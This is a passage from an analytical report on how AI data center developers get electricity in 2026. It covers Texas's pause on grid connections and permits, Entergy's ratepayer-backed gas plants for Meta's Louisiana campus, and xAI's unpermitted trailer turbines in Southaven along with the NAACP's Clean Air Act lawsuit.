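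The two companies could therefore have an answer in about six months. Only they, the local utility, ERCOT and the PUC can take part in the case, which keeps competitors from prolonging it. The review applies only to plants that ERCOT had registered as stand-alone generators by September 1, 2025, so a developer that builds a new plant for its campus avoids it.

In an early case, the PUC approved an AI data center beside a wind farm in July 2026, on condition that the site reduce its load quickly in emergencies. It also limited the site's participation in programs that pay customers to use less power, according to Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*. The wind farm already served another customer under an earlier agreement. Construction Dive reports that commissioners wanted both the data center and that customer to go offline in an emergency, because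 power that one gave up would be of little use to the grid if the other kept running. A gas producer and a group of power companies warned that such terms could put off future projects. PUC staff replied that the law gave the objectors no standing in the case, and the final order didn't address their arguments.

### Studying projects in batches

ERCOT used to study large customers one at a time. If five campuses wanted the same line, each study's result depended on whether the other four campuses went ahead, and one withdrawal could make earlier results useless. Officials called this process "lengthy and repetitive", according to Utility Dive.

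Under the new method, ERCOT studies projects of 75 MW or more in groups and works out how much power each can have. On June 18, 2026, the day FERC issued its orders to the other grid operators, the PUC set the criteria for the first group, known as Batch Zero (E&E News' *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers*). A developer may be offered less power than it asked for, but it no longer has to wait while ERCOT repeats the study for every neighboring project.

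Most applicants had to put up their $50,000 per MW by July 24. ERCOT was to tell utilities how it had classified each project by August 7, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Abbott's order came four days before that deadline.

### What the August order stopped

Abbott told the PUC and ERCOT to verify and audit every data center seeking a connection before any moved forward. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) says developers had to disclose their tax breaks and other public support, their owners, their expected use of electricity and water, and any power plants they were building. They also had to explain what they would do about noise, light and traffic. A project that failed to comply would be denied a connection.

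ERCOT postponed Batch Zero the same day, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). It missed its August 7 deadline and on August 10 asked the PUC to excuse it from its deadlines. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* reports that the PUC had still not ruled on the request at its August 14 meeting. The governor's letter had halted the process before anyone changed the rules, less than two months after regulators approved it.

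ERCOT checked the land, permits and other evidence behind Batch Zero projects of 75 MW or more, and separately sent a broader survey on community impact to data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25 MW or more. It had planned to check the Batch Zero projects while studying them, but now had to finish the checks first.

Early reports disagreed about what the pause covered. According to Mondaq, ERCOT would not let any data center start drawing power until verification was complete. A week later, Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) said the pause did not cover approved sites already under construction. By Epoch AI's estimate, the last two Abilene buildings would have come online during the pause, which fits the second account.

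Sites that supplied all their own power and sites outside ERCOT were also exempt. About 50 counties are outside ERCOT, including El Paso and some in the Panhandle and far East Texas, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). If the $15 billion covers all of these projects, it averages about $300 million per gigawatt. At the rental prices used earlier, a full 1 GW campus would earn that much in about a week, so a delay of several months could cost an AI developer far more in lost computing.

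### The September order and its gaps

On September 21, Abbott also told TCEQ to stop approving environmental permits for data centers. This affected many of the projects left out in August, because even an off-grid gas plant needs an air permit.

| Type of project | August order | September order |
|---|---|---|
| New site seeking an ERCOT connection | Stopped | Also stopped new environmental permits |
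| Approved site under construction | Could continue | Could continue with the permits it had |
| Site with its own power plant and no grid connection | Exempt | Could not get a new air permit |
| Site in Texas but outside ERCOT | Exempt | Could not get a new environmental permit |

The second order was much harder to enforce. Two campaign groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, reported that TCEQ mailed preliminary approvals for three gas projects within days of the letter, according to Kern. Abbott's press secretary replied that the state had approved no permits. TCEQ's automated filing system also kept approving construction permits until the groups noticed. The agency then suspended those permits, shut the system down and made developers apply on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

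The Houston Chronicle later checked 14 projects against state records and satellite images and found that construction had continued at at least six of them (quoted in Off the Kuff's *The data center pause is officially over*). Some developers used permits that TCEQ hadn't suspended, and others had no active permit. Work continued at a $10 billion campus in Hall County after the state told the developer that its permit was suspended. The operators say they complied with TCEQ's orders, and some say the agency gave them permission to continue.

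The two orders differ mainly in how easily they could be enforced. ERCOT could stop new connections by doing nothing, since a campus can't draw grid power without ERCOT's permission. To stop construction, TCEQ would have had to find out who was still building and then act against them at sites across Texas.

### Where the pause stood in December 2026

Abbott lost the election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a moratorium on data center approvals. Ten days later, Abbott's staff told TCEQ to start issuing permits again because ERCOT had collected enough information. One of the first permits went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion gas-powered data center at Starbase, its company town near the Mexican border.

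The November letter concerned only environmental permits, though some press reports treated it as the end of the whole pause. Under the August order, new grid connections still had to wait for the audit. ERCOT was due to finish it by December 10 and present it to the PUC on December 17.

By December 3, developers had answered ERCOT's questions for 95% of the projects, but had agreed to publish their answers for only six of more than 400 (KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026)). ERCOT thought developers might be worried about revealing exact locations, so it offered to publish only the county. Many developers may also have had little to report. In preliminary results quoted in ABC13's *TCEQ resumes data center permits before ordered review is completed*, the developers of 63% of medium-sized projects could not say whether they would supply their own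 power, so they are probably a long way from building.

Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and wants her moratorium to last until the legislature passes new laws. Nancy Sims, a political scientist at the University of Houston, expects it to cover only new projects. "You can't freeze in the middle of construction," she says in La Nación's *Antes de que asuma Hinojosa* (translated from Spanish). Developers have had more than two months' warning and, according to Tom's Hardware, are hurrying to get approvals before she takes office.

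## Meta in Louisiana: a utility builds power plants for one customer

Louisiana's governor, utility regulator and largest utility were all helping Meta, the owner of Facebook, build a data center while Texas was holding up new ones. Eight months after Meta announced the campus, the regulator approved three gas plants for it. The plants will take much longer to build, and the first two won't run until late 2028.

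### From three power plants to ten

Meta announced the campus, called Hyperion, in December 2024 as a $10 billion project in Richland Parish, in Louisiana's poor northeast. The utility, Entergy Louisiana, proposed three combined-cycle plants, which burn gas in one turbine and use the exhaust heat to make steam for a second. The plants would have a total capacity of 2,262 MW and cost $3.2 billion, according to *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (Miller, 2026), a filing for two groups that oppose the project.

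The Louisiana Public Service Commission voted four to one on August 20, 2025 to approve Entergy's plan to build three gas plants for Meta's data center (WWNO, *Entergy’s plan to power new Meta data center gets regulatory approval*, 2025). The vote came two months ahead of schedule, according to RTO Insider's *Louisiana PSC Approves 3 Controversial Gas Plants Ahead of Schedule for Meta*. Entergy had argued that a delay could send Meta to another state, according to a Citigroup report quoted in Energy Connects' *Entergy to Build Three Gas Plants for Meta’s Biggest Data Center*. Entergy is building two of the plants in Richland Parish and the third, which will open later, at its Waterford site in St. Charles Parish.

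Meta bought another 1,400 acres beside the campus in February 2026. In March, Entergy applied to build seven more plants of 754 MW each (Straight Arrow's *In race for AI data centers, regulators move to fast-track Louisiana gas*). Meta now expects to invest more than $50 billion in a campus with 5 GW of computing (Biz New Orleans' *Meta Plan for 7 More Power Plants Draws Scrutiny*). If the 5 GW covers only IT power, cooling would bring the campus to about 6 to 7 GW. The seven proposed plants and the three earlier ones could together supply 7.5 GW.

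The new plants are also much more expensive. The application estimates their cost at more than $16 billion, or about $3 billion per gigawatt, compared with $1.4 billion per gigawatt for the first three. Power lines, batteries and other equipment bring the total to $21.37 billion, according to WWNO's *Entergy wants to fast-track $21B Meta deal as PSC commissioner, advocates sound* (2026). Biz New Orleans' *Entergy Reports 35% Increase in Quarterly Earnings* (2026) gives only $12.9 billion for the proposal. Even $21.37 billion is about $4 billion per gigawatt, less than a tenth of what Foxconn expects a 1 GW site to cost.

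### How the state sped up approval

In September 2025, Governor Jeff Landry ordered state agencies to streamline permits for large industrial projects. In December, the commission adopted a rule known as the Lightning Directive. Qualifying utilities no longer have to seek competing bids to show that a new plant is the cheapest and most reliable choice. Commissioner Davante Lewis, who voted against the directive, says members received the text minutes before the vote.

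On April 15, 2026, the commission voted 4–1 to decide on the seven plants in under eight months. It also dropped the usual recommendation from an administrative law judge, an independent official who weighs the evidence before the commissioners vote (WWNO's *Advocates cite lack of transparency, rising costs as regulators fast-track second Meta* (2026)).

A judge still handled disputes over evidence, and she sided with consumer and environmental groups that wanted to see the calculations behind Meta's forecasts of its power use and jobs. Meta argued that the commission didn't need the calculations and that they could reveal proprietary information. The commission overruled the judge three to one on August 12, according to WWNO's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling that would force Meta to turn over key* (2026).

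WWNO's *Entergy wants their land for Meta’s power lines. They’re suing the regulators* (2026) says officials used nondisclosure agreements to conceal the negotiations, and that an Entergy executive ghostwrote motions that commissioners then filed.

Entergy and local politicians both had reasons to help. Entergy earns a regulated return on what it builds, and after the second Meta deal it raised its four-year spending plan from $43 billion to $57 billion (T&D World's *Entergy Boosts Four-Year Capex Plan by $14B on Back of Meta Deal*). Commissioner Foster Campbell, whose district includes the campus, wanted jobs there and told colleagues he was "1,000%" for the first deal, The Center Square reports.

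### Who pays for plants that outlast the contract

Entergy's first contract with Meta runs for 15 years, with up to three five-year extensions, but Entergy is writing off the plants over 30 years. Meta must pay a minimum monthly charge, which Entergy says covers the yearly cost of the new equipment while the contract lasts. Neither the contract nor the amount of the charge is public. WWNO reports that Meta covers all the power plant costs for those 15 years but not the cost of a new transmission line, which The Lens puts at $550 million.

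After that, other customers may have to pay for whatever remains. If Entergy writes off an equal share of the plants' cost each year, the remainder is:

Cost left at the end = building cost × (1 − contract years ÷ plant life)

| | First three plants | Seven more plants |
|---|---|---|
| Building cost | $3.2 billion (original estimate) | More than $16 billion |
| Contract | 15 years | 20 years |
| Assumed plant life | 30 years | 30 years |
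| Cost left at the end | About $1.6 billion | About $5.3 billion |

The remainder for the first deal could be larger, because one of the plants Entergy is building for Meta is already over its original budget, according to Hawkins (2026), *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval for seven*.

Entergy reasonably argues that if Meta doesn't renew the first deal in 2041, the three plants can replace old ones that the company would have to retire anyway. It expects the deal to raise or lower a household's monthly bill by about a dollar. Lewis, who cast the only vote against the deal, agreed that it had strong consumer protections but wanted any later deal to be better.

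He considers the second deal riskier because Entergy has no comparable group of aging plants for the seven new ones to replace. Entergy replies that Meta will pay its full cost of service and that the two deals will benefit other customers by about $2.65 billion over 20 years (Entergy (2026)). An expert for the opposing groups testified that the benefits would disappear if Entergy's assumptions were off by 3.5%. Meta also promised $260 million for bill assistance and energy efficiency, but that is small compared with the $5.3 billion that could remain.

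Consumer advocates opposed the first deal, as did the Louisiana Energy Users Group, which represents industrial customers, who would also share any costs that Meta left unpaid. Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association settled with Entergy, partly in return for renewable energy commitments that are not legally binding. The Sierra Club has been more critical of the second deal, and its consultant warned in October 2026 that existing customers could be left paying for the plants after Meta's contract ends.

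### What happens if Meta leaves early

The customer is Laidley, a company that Meta set up for the project. Its contract includes termination payments, which are partly covered by credit insurance and a guarantee from Meta, Laidley's parent company. The guarantee has a cap, so it may not cover all the costs.

In October 2025, Meta announced a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, whose side took 80% of the campus. The venture, called Beignet, now owns Laidley. Meta rents the campus on four-year leases and could leave as early as 2033, but it would have to compensate investors if the campus then sold for too little.

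Miller argues that the new structure removes much of the protection for other customers, because Beignet has no assets besides the campus and has signed no guarantee of its own. If Meta left, Laidley would still owe the payments under its 15-year contract, but Entergy might be unable to collect them if Laidley had no tenant and bondholders had first claim on the campus. Entergy might still be able to enforce Meta's original guarantee. Entergy said it had a legal opinion on the matter, but according to Miller it never gave that opinion to the other parties. The commission declined to investigate (Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe Into*).

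### Why the plants still take years

Entergy told the commission that the first plants and their lines would take three to four years to build, S&P Global reports. Turbines are scarce, and new gas plants can take up to five years, according to Straight Arrow's *Louisiana utility’s plan to buy Texas power plant derailed over ratepayer cost*. Approving the seven additional plants on the day Entergy applied would have saved less than nine months.

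| | First three plants | Seven more plants |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 2,262 MW | 5,278 MW |
| Approval | August 2025, about 8 months after Meta announced the campus | Vote due December 16, 2026, almost 9 months after the application |
| Operation | First two in late 2028, more than 3 years after approval | Early 2030s, at least 3 years after approval |
| Who could stop them | The commission, the air regulator or a court | The same |

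The second project includes about 240 miles of power lines, which need land as well as equipment. Dustin McAnn, a cattle farmer almost 80 miles from the campus, learned about one of them from a survey stake in front of his barn. He says Entergy is threatening to take the land through expropriation, a legal process that lets it force a sale.

Meta's demand may grow before the plants are ready. Entergy tried to buy Cottonwood, an existing 1.26 GW gas plant in Texas, for $1.8 billion. It said it needed the plant for growth unrelated to data centers, but testimony prepared for the commission attributed the near-term shortage mainly to Meta. Entergy dropped the purchase after an estimate that it would add $9 a month to the average household's bill, though the company may try again on different terms.

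Entergy's approach should eventually provide several times as much power as xAI got at Colossus 2 in 16 months, but too late for a developer in a close race. A developer whose power use triples every year, as OpenAI's roughly has, needs nine times as much after two years, and even the first of Entergy's plants take longer than that.

### Whether Louisiana could withdraw its help

On November 9, 2026, McAnn's landowners' coalition and two other groups sued the commission. They say the state constitution required it to notify the public before adopting the Lightning Directive. On December 2 they asked a judge to stop the December 16 vote (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote on Entergy's Meta gas*). A win could send the seven plants back to a slower review. It would probably not affect the first three, because the commission approved them before the directive existed.

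Elections can also change the commission. Entergy originally wanted the vote on November 18, after the elections but before the new commissioners took office. Entergy has since reached a settlement with commission staff, but the commissioners don't have to accept it. In October the state announced that data centers seeking tax exemptions would have to protect other customers from infrastructure costs.

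Even after construction starts, regulators can refuse to let a utility charge customers for costs it incurred imprudently. In 2019, South Carolina's commission barred a utility from recovering $1.96 billion it had spent on an abandoned nuclear project, because the utility had withheld important information. Louisiana's commission kept its power to review Entergy's management of the Meta contract. If it barred Entergy from passing costs on to customers, Entergy's shareholders would bear them, which might make other utilities more cautious about building for a single customer.

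### Local and state pauses

Elsewhere, many governments have gone further and stopped accepting applications for new data centers. Such a pause, or moratorium, usually lasts several months to a year while officials write new rules. Estimates of how many places have one vary widely:

- The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, counted 54 local moratoria in July 2026 (S&P Global).
- The National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that had tried or passed a moratorium or ban, including three permanent bans, as Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans* reports.
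- More than 100 local governments had passed bans or other restrictions by August, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).
- SemiAnalysis counted more than 300 local moratoria in October (Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*).

The League's count is probably the best guide to how many local governments have acted, because the League represents them and tracks individual decisions, but it is not exhaustive. The SemiAnalysis audit is more useful for judging the effect on power supply. SemiAnalysis found that pauses outside Texas would probably delay only three projects, which account for 2.3 GW of the roughly 21 GW planned in the affected areas. Most pauses exclude the project's site, cover a permit the project doesn't need, or come at the wrong time to stop it.

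Other forms of opposition may be more effective. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers, counted 75 projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026 (EC&M, *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation*). Of the 47 local votes decided that year by November 4, 46 favored tighter controls (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

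New York imposed the first statewide pause on very large AI data centers on July 14, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul's order denies them permits until July 2027 unless they pass an environmental and economic review. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium because it had no exemption for a data center planned at a former mill (Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*). Texas paused new grid connections in August. After the November elections, nine states that together have 41% of planned US data center capacity had a governor or governor-elect who had imposed or promised a pause, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*.

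Developers have challenged some moratoria in court, and several local governments have withdrawn or replaced theirs in response (Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*). Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a moratorium after a state senator said they had no authority to impose one and warned of legal action (KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026)).

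Rystad Energy expects tougher contracts to have a more lasting effect than pauses (*Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline*, 2026). Only 16% of the planned capacity it expects developers to build still needs approval. Slow construction is a bigger problem, delaying nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027–28. From January 2027, Virginia will require new large customers to commit for 14 years and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. A 1 GW campus could have to provide $1.5 billion, 30 times the $50 million that Texas requires, so Virginia's rule should deter speculators much more effectively.

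## xAI in Memphis and Southaven: building first and seeking permits later

Between August 2025 and July 2026, xAI brought 69 gas turbines with a combined output of about 1.7 GW to a site in Southaven, Mississippi, without an air permit for any of them. They power Colossus 2, its data center just across the state line in Memphis. In October 2026 a federal judge ruled that the turbines did not qualify for the exemption xAI had relied on. By then Colossus 2 was one of the largest AI data centers in the world. To build it, xAI needed help from state and federal officials but little power from the grid.

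### Colossus 1

xAI first used temporary turbines at Colossus 1, an older data center in another part of Memphis. The company says it built the site in 122 days. The other known dates fit this claim. An xAI subsidiary began leasing the property on March 22, 2024, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which the civil rights organization filed in a lawsuit over the turbines in Southaven, and the data center started up that July.

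A grid connection took much longer. The city's utility and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies it, were providing 150 MW by May 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. govt asks court to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI*. While it waited, xAI ran the site on gas turbines mounted on trailers.

| Date | Power supply at Colossus 1 | Capacity | Source |
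|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 16 turbines | About 105 MW | NAACP |
| March 31, 2025 | 35 turbines | 421 MW | NAACP |
| May 2025 | Grid connection | 150 MW | Tom's Hardware |

The turbine figures are the NAACP's allegations, though thermal images also showed at least 35 turbines on the site. xAI had applied for a permit for only 15. The NAACP says the company installed the turbines without an air permit and eventually got a permit for a different set. That permit limits the site to 87 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, gases that form smog.

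In May 2026, xAI agreed to give Anthropic, a competitor, access to 300 MW of computing capacity at Colossus 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026).

The NAACP also alleges that Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, told a public meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus 1.

### Mississippi's four-day answer

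In July 2025 an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech acquired land in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from Colossus 2. The chips are in Tennessee, but the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) regulates the turbines. Mayo wrote to MDEQ on July 25 that xAI planned to use turbines in Southaven and believed it could do so without permits.

MDEQ agreed four days later. It considered the turbines "mobile" because each would stay on a trailer, and temporary because each would leave within 12 months. The first three arrived on August 1, a week after Mayo's email.

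A year later MDEQ published a full list of the turbines, with their arrival dates and total expected output, in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026).

| Date | Turbines on site | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 | 364 MW |
| January 6, 2026 | 27 | 505 MW |
| April 14, 2026, when the NAACP sued | 37 | 805 MW |
| May 9, 2026 | 58 | 1,387 MW |
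| June 10, 2026 | 60 | 1,432 MW |
| July 15, 2026 | 69 | 1,702 MW |

xAI added 882 MW in less than seven weeks between March 24 and May 9, 2026. That is more than the output of one of the 754 MW plants that Entergy is building for Meta, which take more than three years.

Turbine capacity roughly kept pace with the data center's demand for power. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Colossus 2 needed up to about 335 MW in October 2025, when xAI had 364 MW of turbines, and about 1,320 MW in June 2026, when it had 1,432 MW. The turbines could therefore have powered the whole site, although not all of them ran all the time. Thermal images from October 31, 2025, showed at least nine of the 18 operating. The turbine figures assume a temperature of 59°F, and turbines produce less power in a Memphis summer.

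Outsiders had trouble keeping count of the turbines. The NAACP's complaint lists 27 with at least 495 MW, based partly on a satellite image taken a week before it sued, but the state's list already had 37. Court filings put the number at 57 in mid-May, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*, while the state's list had 58.

MDEQ didn't require xAI to report new turbines in advance. When Rozier asked whether there was any limit on their number, the department said it was "evaluating the situation" (Rozier, 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*).

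### The permanent plant and the five-month extension

While the temporary turbines were running, xAI applied for a permit for a permanent plant on the same land. Mississippi's permit board approved it in March 2026 after about seven months, despite overwhelming public opposition, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. The permit covers 41 turbines totaling 1,200 MW. The NAACP quotes emails between state and federal officials about a "rush to get this permit finalized".

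The permanent plant should be much cleaner. Its permit allows about 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or 0.35 tons per megawatt. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 temporary turbines could emit about 1,700 tons, or 3.4 tons per megawatt. Only 14 of the 69 temporary turbines have selective catalytic reduction, which uses a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The others inject purified water to limit the pollution, and the NAACP says better equipment could cut their nitrogen oxides by 90% or more.

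The permanent turbines then arrived late because of supply problems. On July 30, 2026, MDEQ agreed to let 13 of the 14 cleaner temporary turbines stay beyond their original 12 months, until December 31. The first three got an extra five months. xAI agreed to bring in no more temporary turbines after July 15, the day the last two arrived.

The order also gives every other turbine a retirement date and requires xAI to tell MDEQ every two weeks which ones it has shut down. In return, MDEQ agreed that the turbines had not broken Mississippi's permit rules. Environmental groups objected that xAI could keep polluting illegally for another year, as Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order* reports.

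| Retirement deadline | Turbines leaving | Output lost | Output left |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18–28, 2026 | 11 | 273 MW | 1,429 MW |
| December 17, 2026 | 2 | 50 MW | 1,379 MW |
| December 31, 2026 | 14 | 182 MW | 1,197 MW |
| March–July 2027 | 42 | 1,197 MW | None |

xAI expected the permanent plant to be ready in early 2027, according to court documents cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). If it is much later than that, xAI will need another extension or a lot more power from the grid. Even the finished plant would fall about 120 MW short of Colossus 2's estimated peak load in June 2026, and xAI is still expanding the site.

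If xAI had waited for the permanent plant, it would have had no power from Southaven for the first year and a half. The permit accounts for only about seven months of that time, and getting and installing the turbines accounts for most of the rest.

### When a turbine on a trailer is stationary

The US Clean Air Act regulates mobile sources of pollution, such as vehicles, separately from stationary ones. Federal courts can enforce each state's plan for meeting federal air standards once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved it. Mississippi's plan requires a permit before anyone builds a new stationary source, but exempts mobile sources.

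MDEQ applied that exemption to turbines on trailers. The NAACP argues that mobile sources are machines that pollute while they move, such as cars, trains and construction equipment. EPA's emission standards for turbines support this reading, because they define a turbine as stationary, even on a vehicle, if it doesn't propel itself and isn't meant to move while working. The NAACP adds that the plan makes no exception for equipment that stays less than a year.

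The turbines in Southaven are also hard to move. Each weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The NAACP says that xAI laid concrete pads for them and installed transformers, gas lines and exhaust stacks as tall as a three-story building.

A stationary plant needs a stricter federal review before construction if it could emit 250 tons or more a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. This threshold applies in places that officially meet federal air standards, as Southaven's county does. The developer has to:

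- use a computer model to show that the plant won't push pollution above federal limits;
- meet emission limits based on the best available control technology, which regulators choose for each plant after weighing costs and energy use;
- let the public see the application and comment on it;
- wait for the permit before starting construction.

By the NAACP's estimate, the first 27 turbines could emit almost seven times the threshold.

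On January 15, 2026, EPA published new emission standards for turbines. In the explanation, it repeated that a turbine can be mounted on a trailer "for portability and still be considered stationary". Tom's Hardware describes this as closing a loophole, but Greenberg Traurig notes that the parties may dispute whether a statement about emission standards also settles which turbines need a review before construction. EPA didn't order xAI to stop, and six months later its administrator took the company's side in court.

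### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue a polluter when regulators don't act, but for some claims they have to give 60 days' notice. The NAACP gave notice on February 13, 2026, and sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14. xAI had added ten turbines in the meantime. The NAACP made three claims:

1. xAI built and operated a stationary source without the permits that Mississippi's plan requires.
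2. The plant was large enough to need the stricter federal review and the best pollution controls, and had neither.
3. It could emit about 19 tons a year of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, and did not meet the federal rules for plants that can emit more than 10 tons.

The NAACP wants the court to shut the turbines down until they have permits and proper controls, and to fine xAI up to $124,426 a day for each violation. On May 6 it also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines before the case is over. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down Gas* (2026) quotes the NAACP's argument that "there is nothing 'mobile'" about the plant. xAI added another 15 turbines totaling 427 MW after that request.

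xAI argued that it had relied on MDEQ's letter, that the turbines were mobile, that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that the Clean Air Act's provision for private lawsuits was unconstitutional.

### The federal government takes xAI's side

On June 15 the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed for good. It argued that the lawsuit would cut off power to AI that "supports the Department of War's military operations", as Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026) reports. A Pentagon official said in a declaration that the military uses a version of Grok, xAI's language model, for intelligence and choosing targets, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. The military had used it in operations in Iran.

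The government also argued that EPA had rejected the NAACP's view of the permit rules, and that private groups could not override the government's enforcement decisions. EPA was missing from the original motion, apparently by mistake. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, gave his support in July, according to *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026).

Greenberg Traurig finds a problem with the enforcement argument because choosing not to punish a violation is different from deciding that a company didn't need a permit. A court may not have to follow the second kind of decision if EPA made it informally, and opponents may be able to challenge it if EPA made it formally.

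Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, also supported xAI. He wrote that shutting down the turbines would cause an "immediate and substantial disruption to the state's economy", according to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*. xAI has promised to invest $20 billion in data centers in the state.

### What the judge has decided

Judge Debra Brown refused the Justice Department's request on October 19. According to Truthout, she wrote that the court did not consider the national security concerns "relevant" to the case.

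On October 30 she also refused xAI's request to dismiss the lawsuit. She ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan, that the NAACP can sue, and that private lawsuits under the Clean Air Act are constitutional. She accepted that MDEQ had told xAI its view, but held that this view does not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

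The ruling badly weakens xAI's main defense. It does not establish how much the turbines pollute or how many violations xAI committed, because a judge considering such a request generally assumes the facts in the complaint are true. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* notes the emission figures remain the NAACP's allegations.

The October rulings left the injunction undecided. The court had scheduled a hearing for August 24 but postponed it. On November 30 the government was asking for permission to appeal the refusal to dismiss the case (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). If the appeal delays the case until next summer, xAI may already have removed the turbines, and the court would have little left to decide except the fines.

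Neighbors are suing separately over the noise. Fearn reports in *Amazon, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI face lawsuits over data centre noise issues* that xAI has spent more than $20 million trying to muffle the turbines with a wall, an earth barrier and trees. People more than a mile away still complain that they can't sleep. The plaintiffs want compensation and less noise. Most noise lawsuits against data centers don't seek to close the facilities.

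### Fines and the cost of an injunction

If the court counted the NAACP's three claims as three violations and imposed the maximum fine for each, xAI would owe about $373,000 a day, or about $182 million from August 1, 2025, to December 1, 2026.

The energy research firm Cleanview estimates that AI data centers can earn $10 to $12 million a year per megawatt, according to Scientific American. The first 505 MW in Southaven could therefore support revenue of roughly $14 to $17 million a day. The maximum fine would be 2 to 3% of that revenue, or closer to 1% of revenue at the data center's June 2026 size. The fine could be much higher if the court counted each turbine as a separate violation, but the NAACP treats the plant as a single source in its complaint.

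An injunction would cost far more. At Cleanview's rates, losing all 1,320 MW would cost $36 to $43 million a day, or $3.3 to $4 billion over three months. Benzinga's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown* (2026) reports that xAI warned the court Grok would "largely cease to function" without power from Southaven. xAI has an interest in making a shutdown sound disastrous, but it probably couldn't move Grok to Colossus 1 quickly, since it has rented much of that site to Anthropic.

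The shutdown would probably last until the permanent plant was ready. xAI could apply for permits for the temporary turbines, but if these took as long as the first permit, they would arrive in about seven months, when nearly all of the turbines would have to be removed anyway. A judge could also choose a milder remedy, such as a gradual shutdown or an order to reduce pollution. The 14 cleaner turbines alone would supply 182 MW, about a seventh of what Colossus 2 needs.

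If the permanent plant opens on time, an injunction in December 2026 would stop xAI's computing at Southaven for only a few months. The same injunction a year earlier would have stopped it for well over a year.

### How far xAI acted on its own

| Case | Power | Time | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 turbines | 421 MW | About a year from the start of the lease | The local air regulator or a court |
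| Colossus 1 grid connection | 150 MW | About 14 months from the start of the lease | The city's utility or TVA |
| Southaven temporary turbines | 1,702 MW | Just under a year from Mayo's email | MDEQ, EPA or a court |
| Southaven permanent plant | 1,200 MW | About a year and a half, if it opens in early 2027 | MDEQ's permit board, EPA or a court |

xAI avoided the wait for a large grid connection and, at first, for an air permit. It did not act against the government's will. It asked MDEQ before the first turbine arrived and built the plant only after the department agreed. MDEQ could have demanded a permit in July 2025 or limited the number of turbines at any time afterward. When the NAACP sued, the Justice Department, the Pentagon, EPA and the governor all defended the company.

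Southaven therefore shows how fast a developer can grow when its regulators are willing to help, but it offers little evidence of what would happen if they weren't. A hostile regulator could easily have found the turbines, which are too large and hot to hide. Photographers found them from the air within three months, although public counts later fell behind the actual number.

xAI also depended on several companies and public bodies for its power:

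- **Gas supply.** The turbines need a constant supply of gas from a pipeline. A government that wanted to stop them could order the pipeline company to cut it off, without sending anyone into the plant.
- **Grid power.** Colossus 1 still relied on the local utility and TVA for 150 MW.
- **Turbines.** xAI could grow quickly because other companies had already built turbines that fit on trailers. The state's list includes three product lines and several generations of one of them, which suggests that xAI took whatever it could find.

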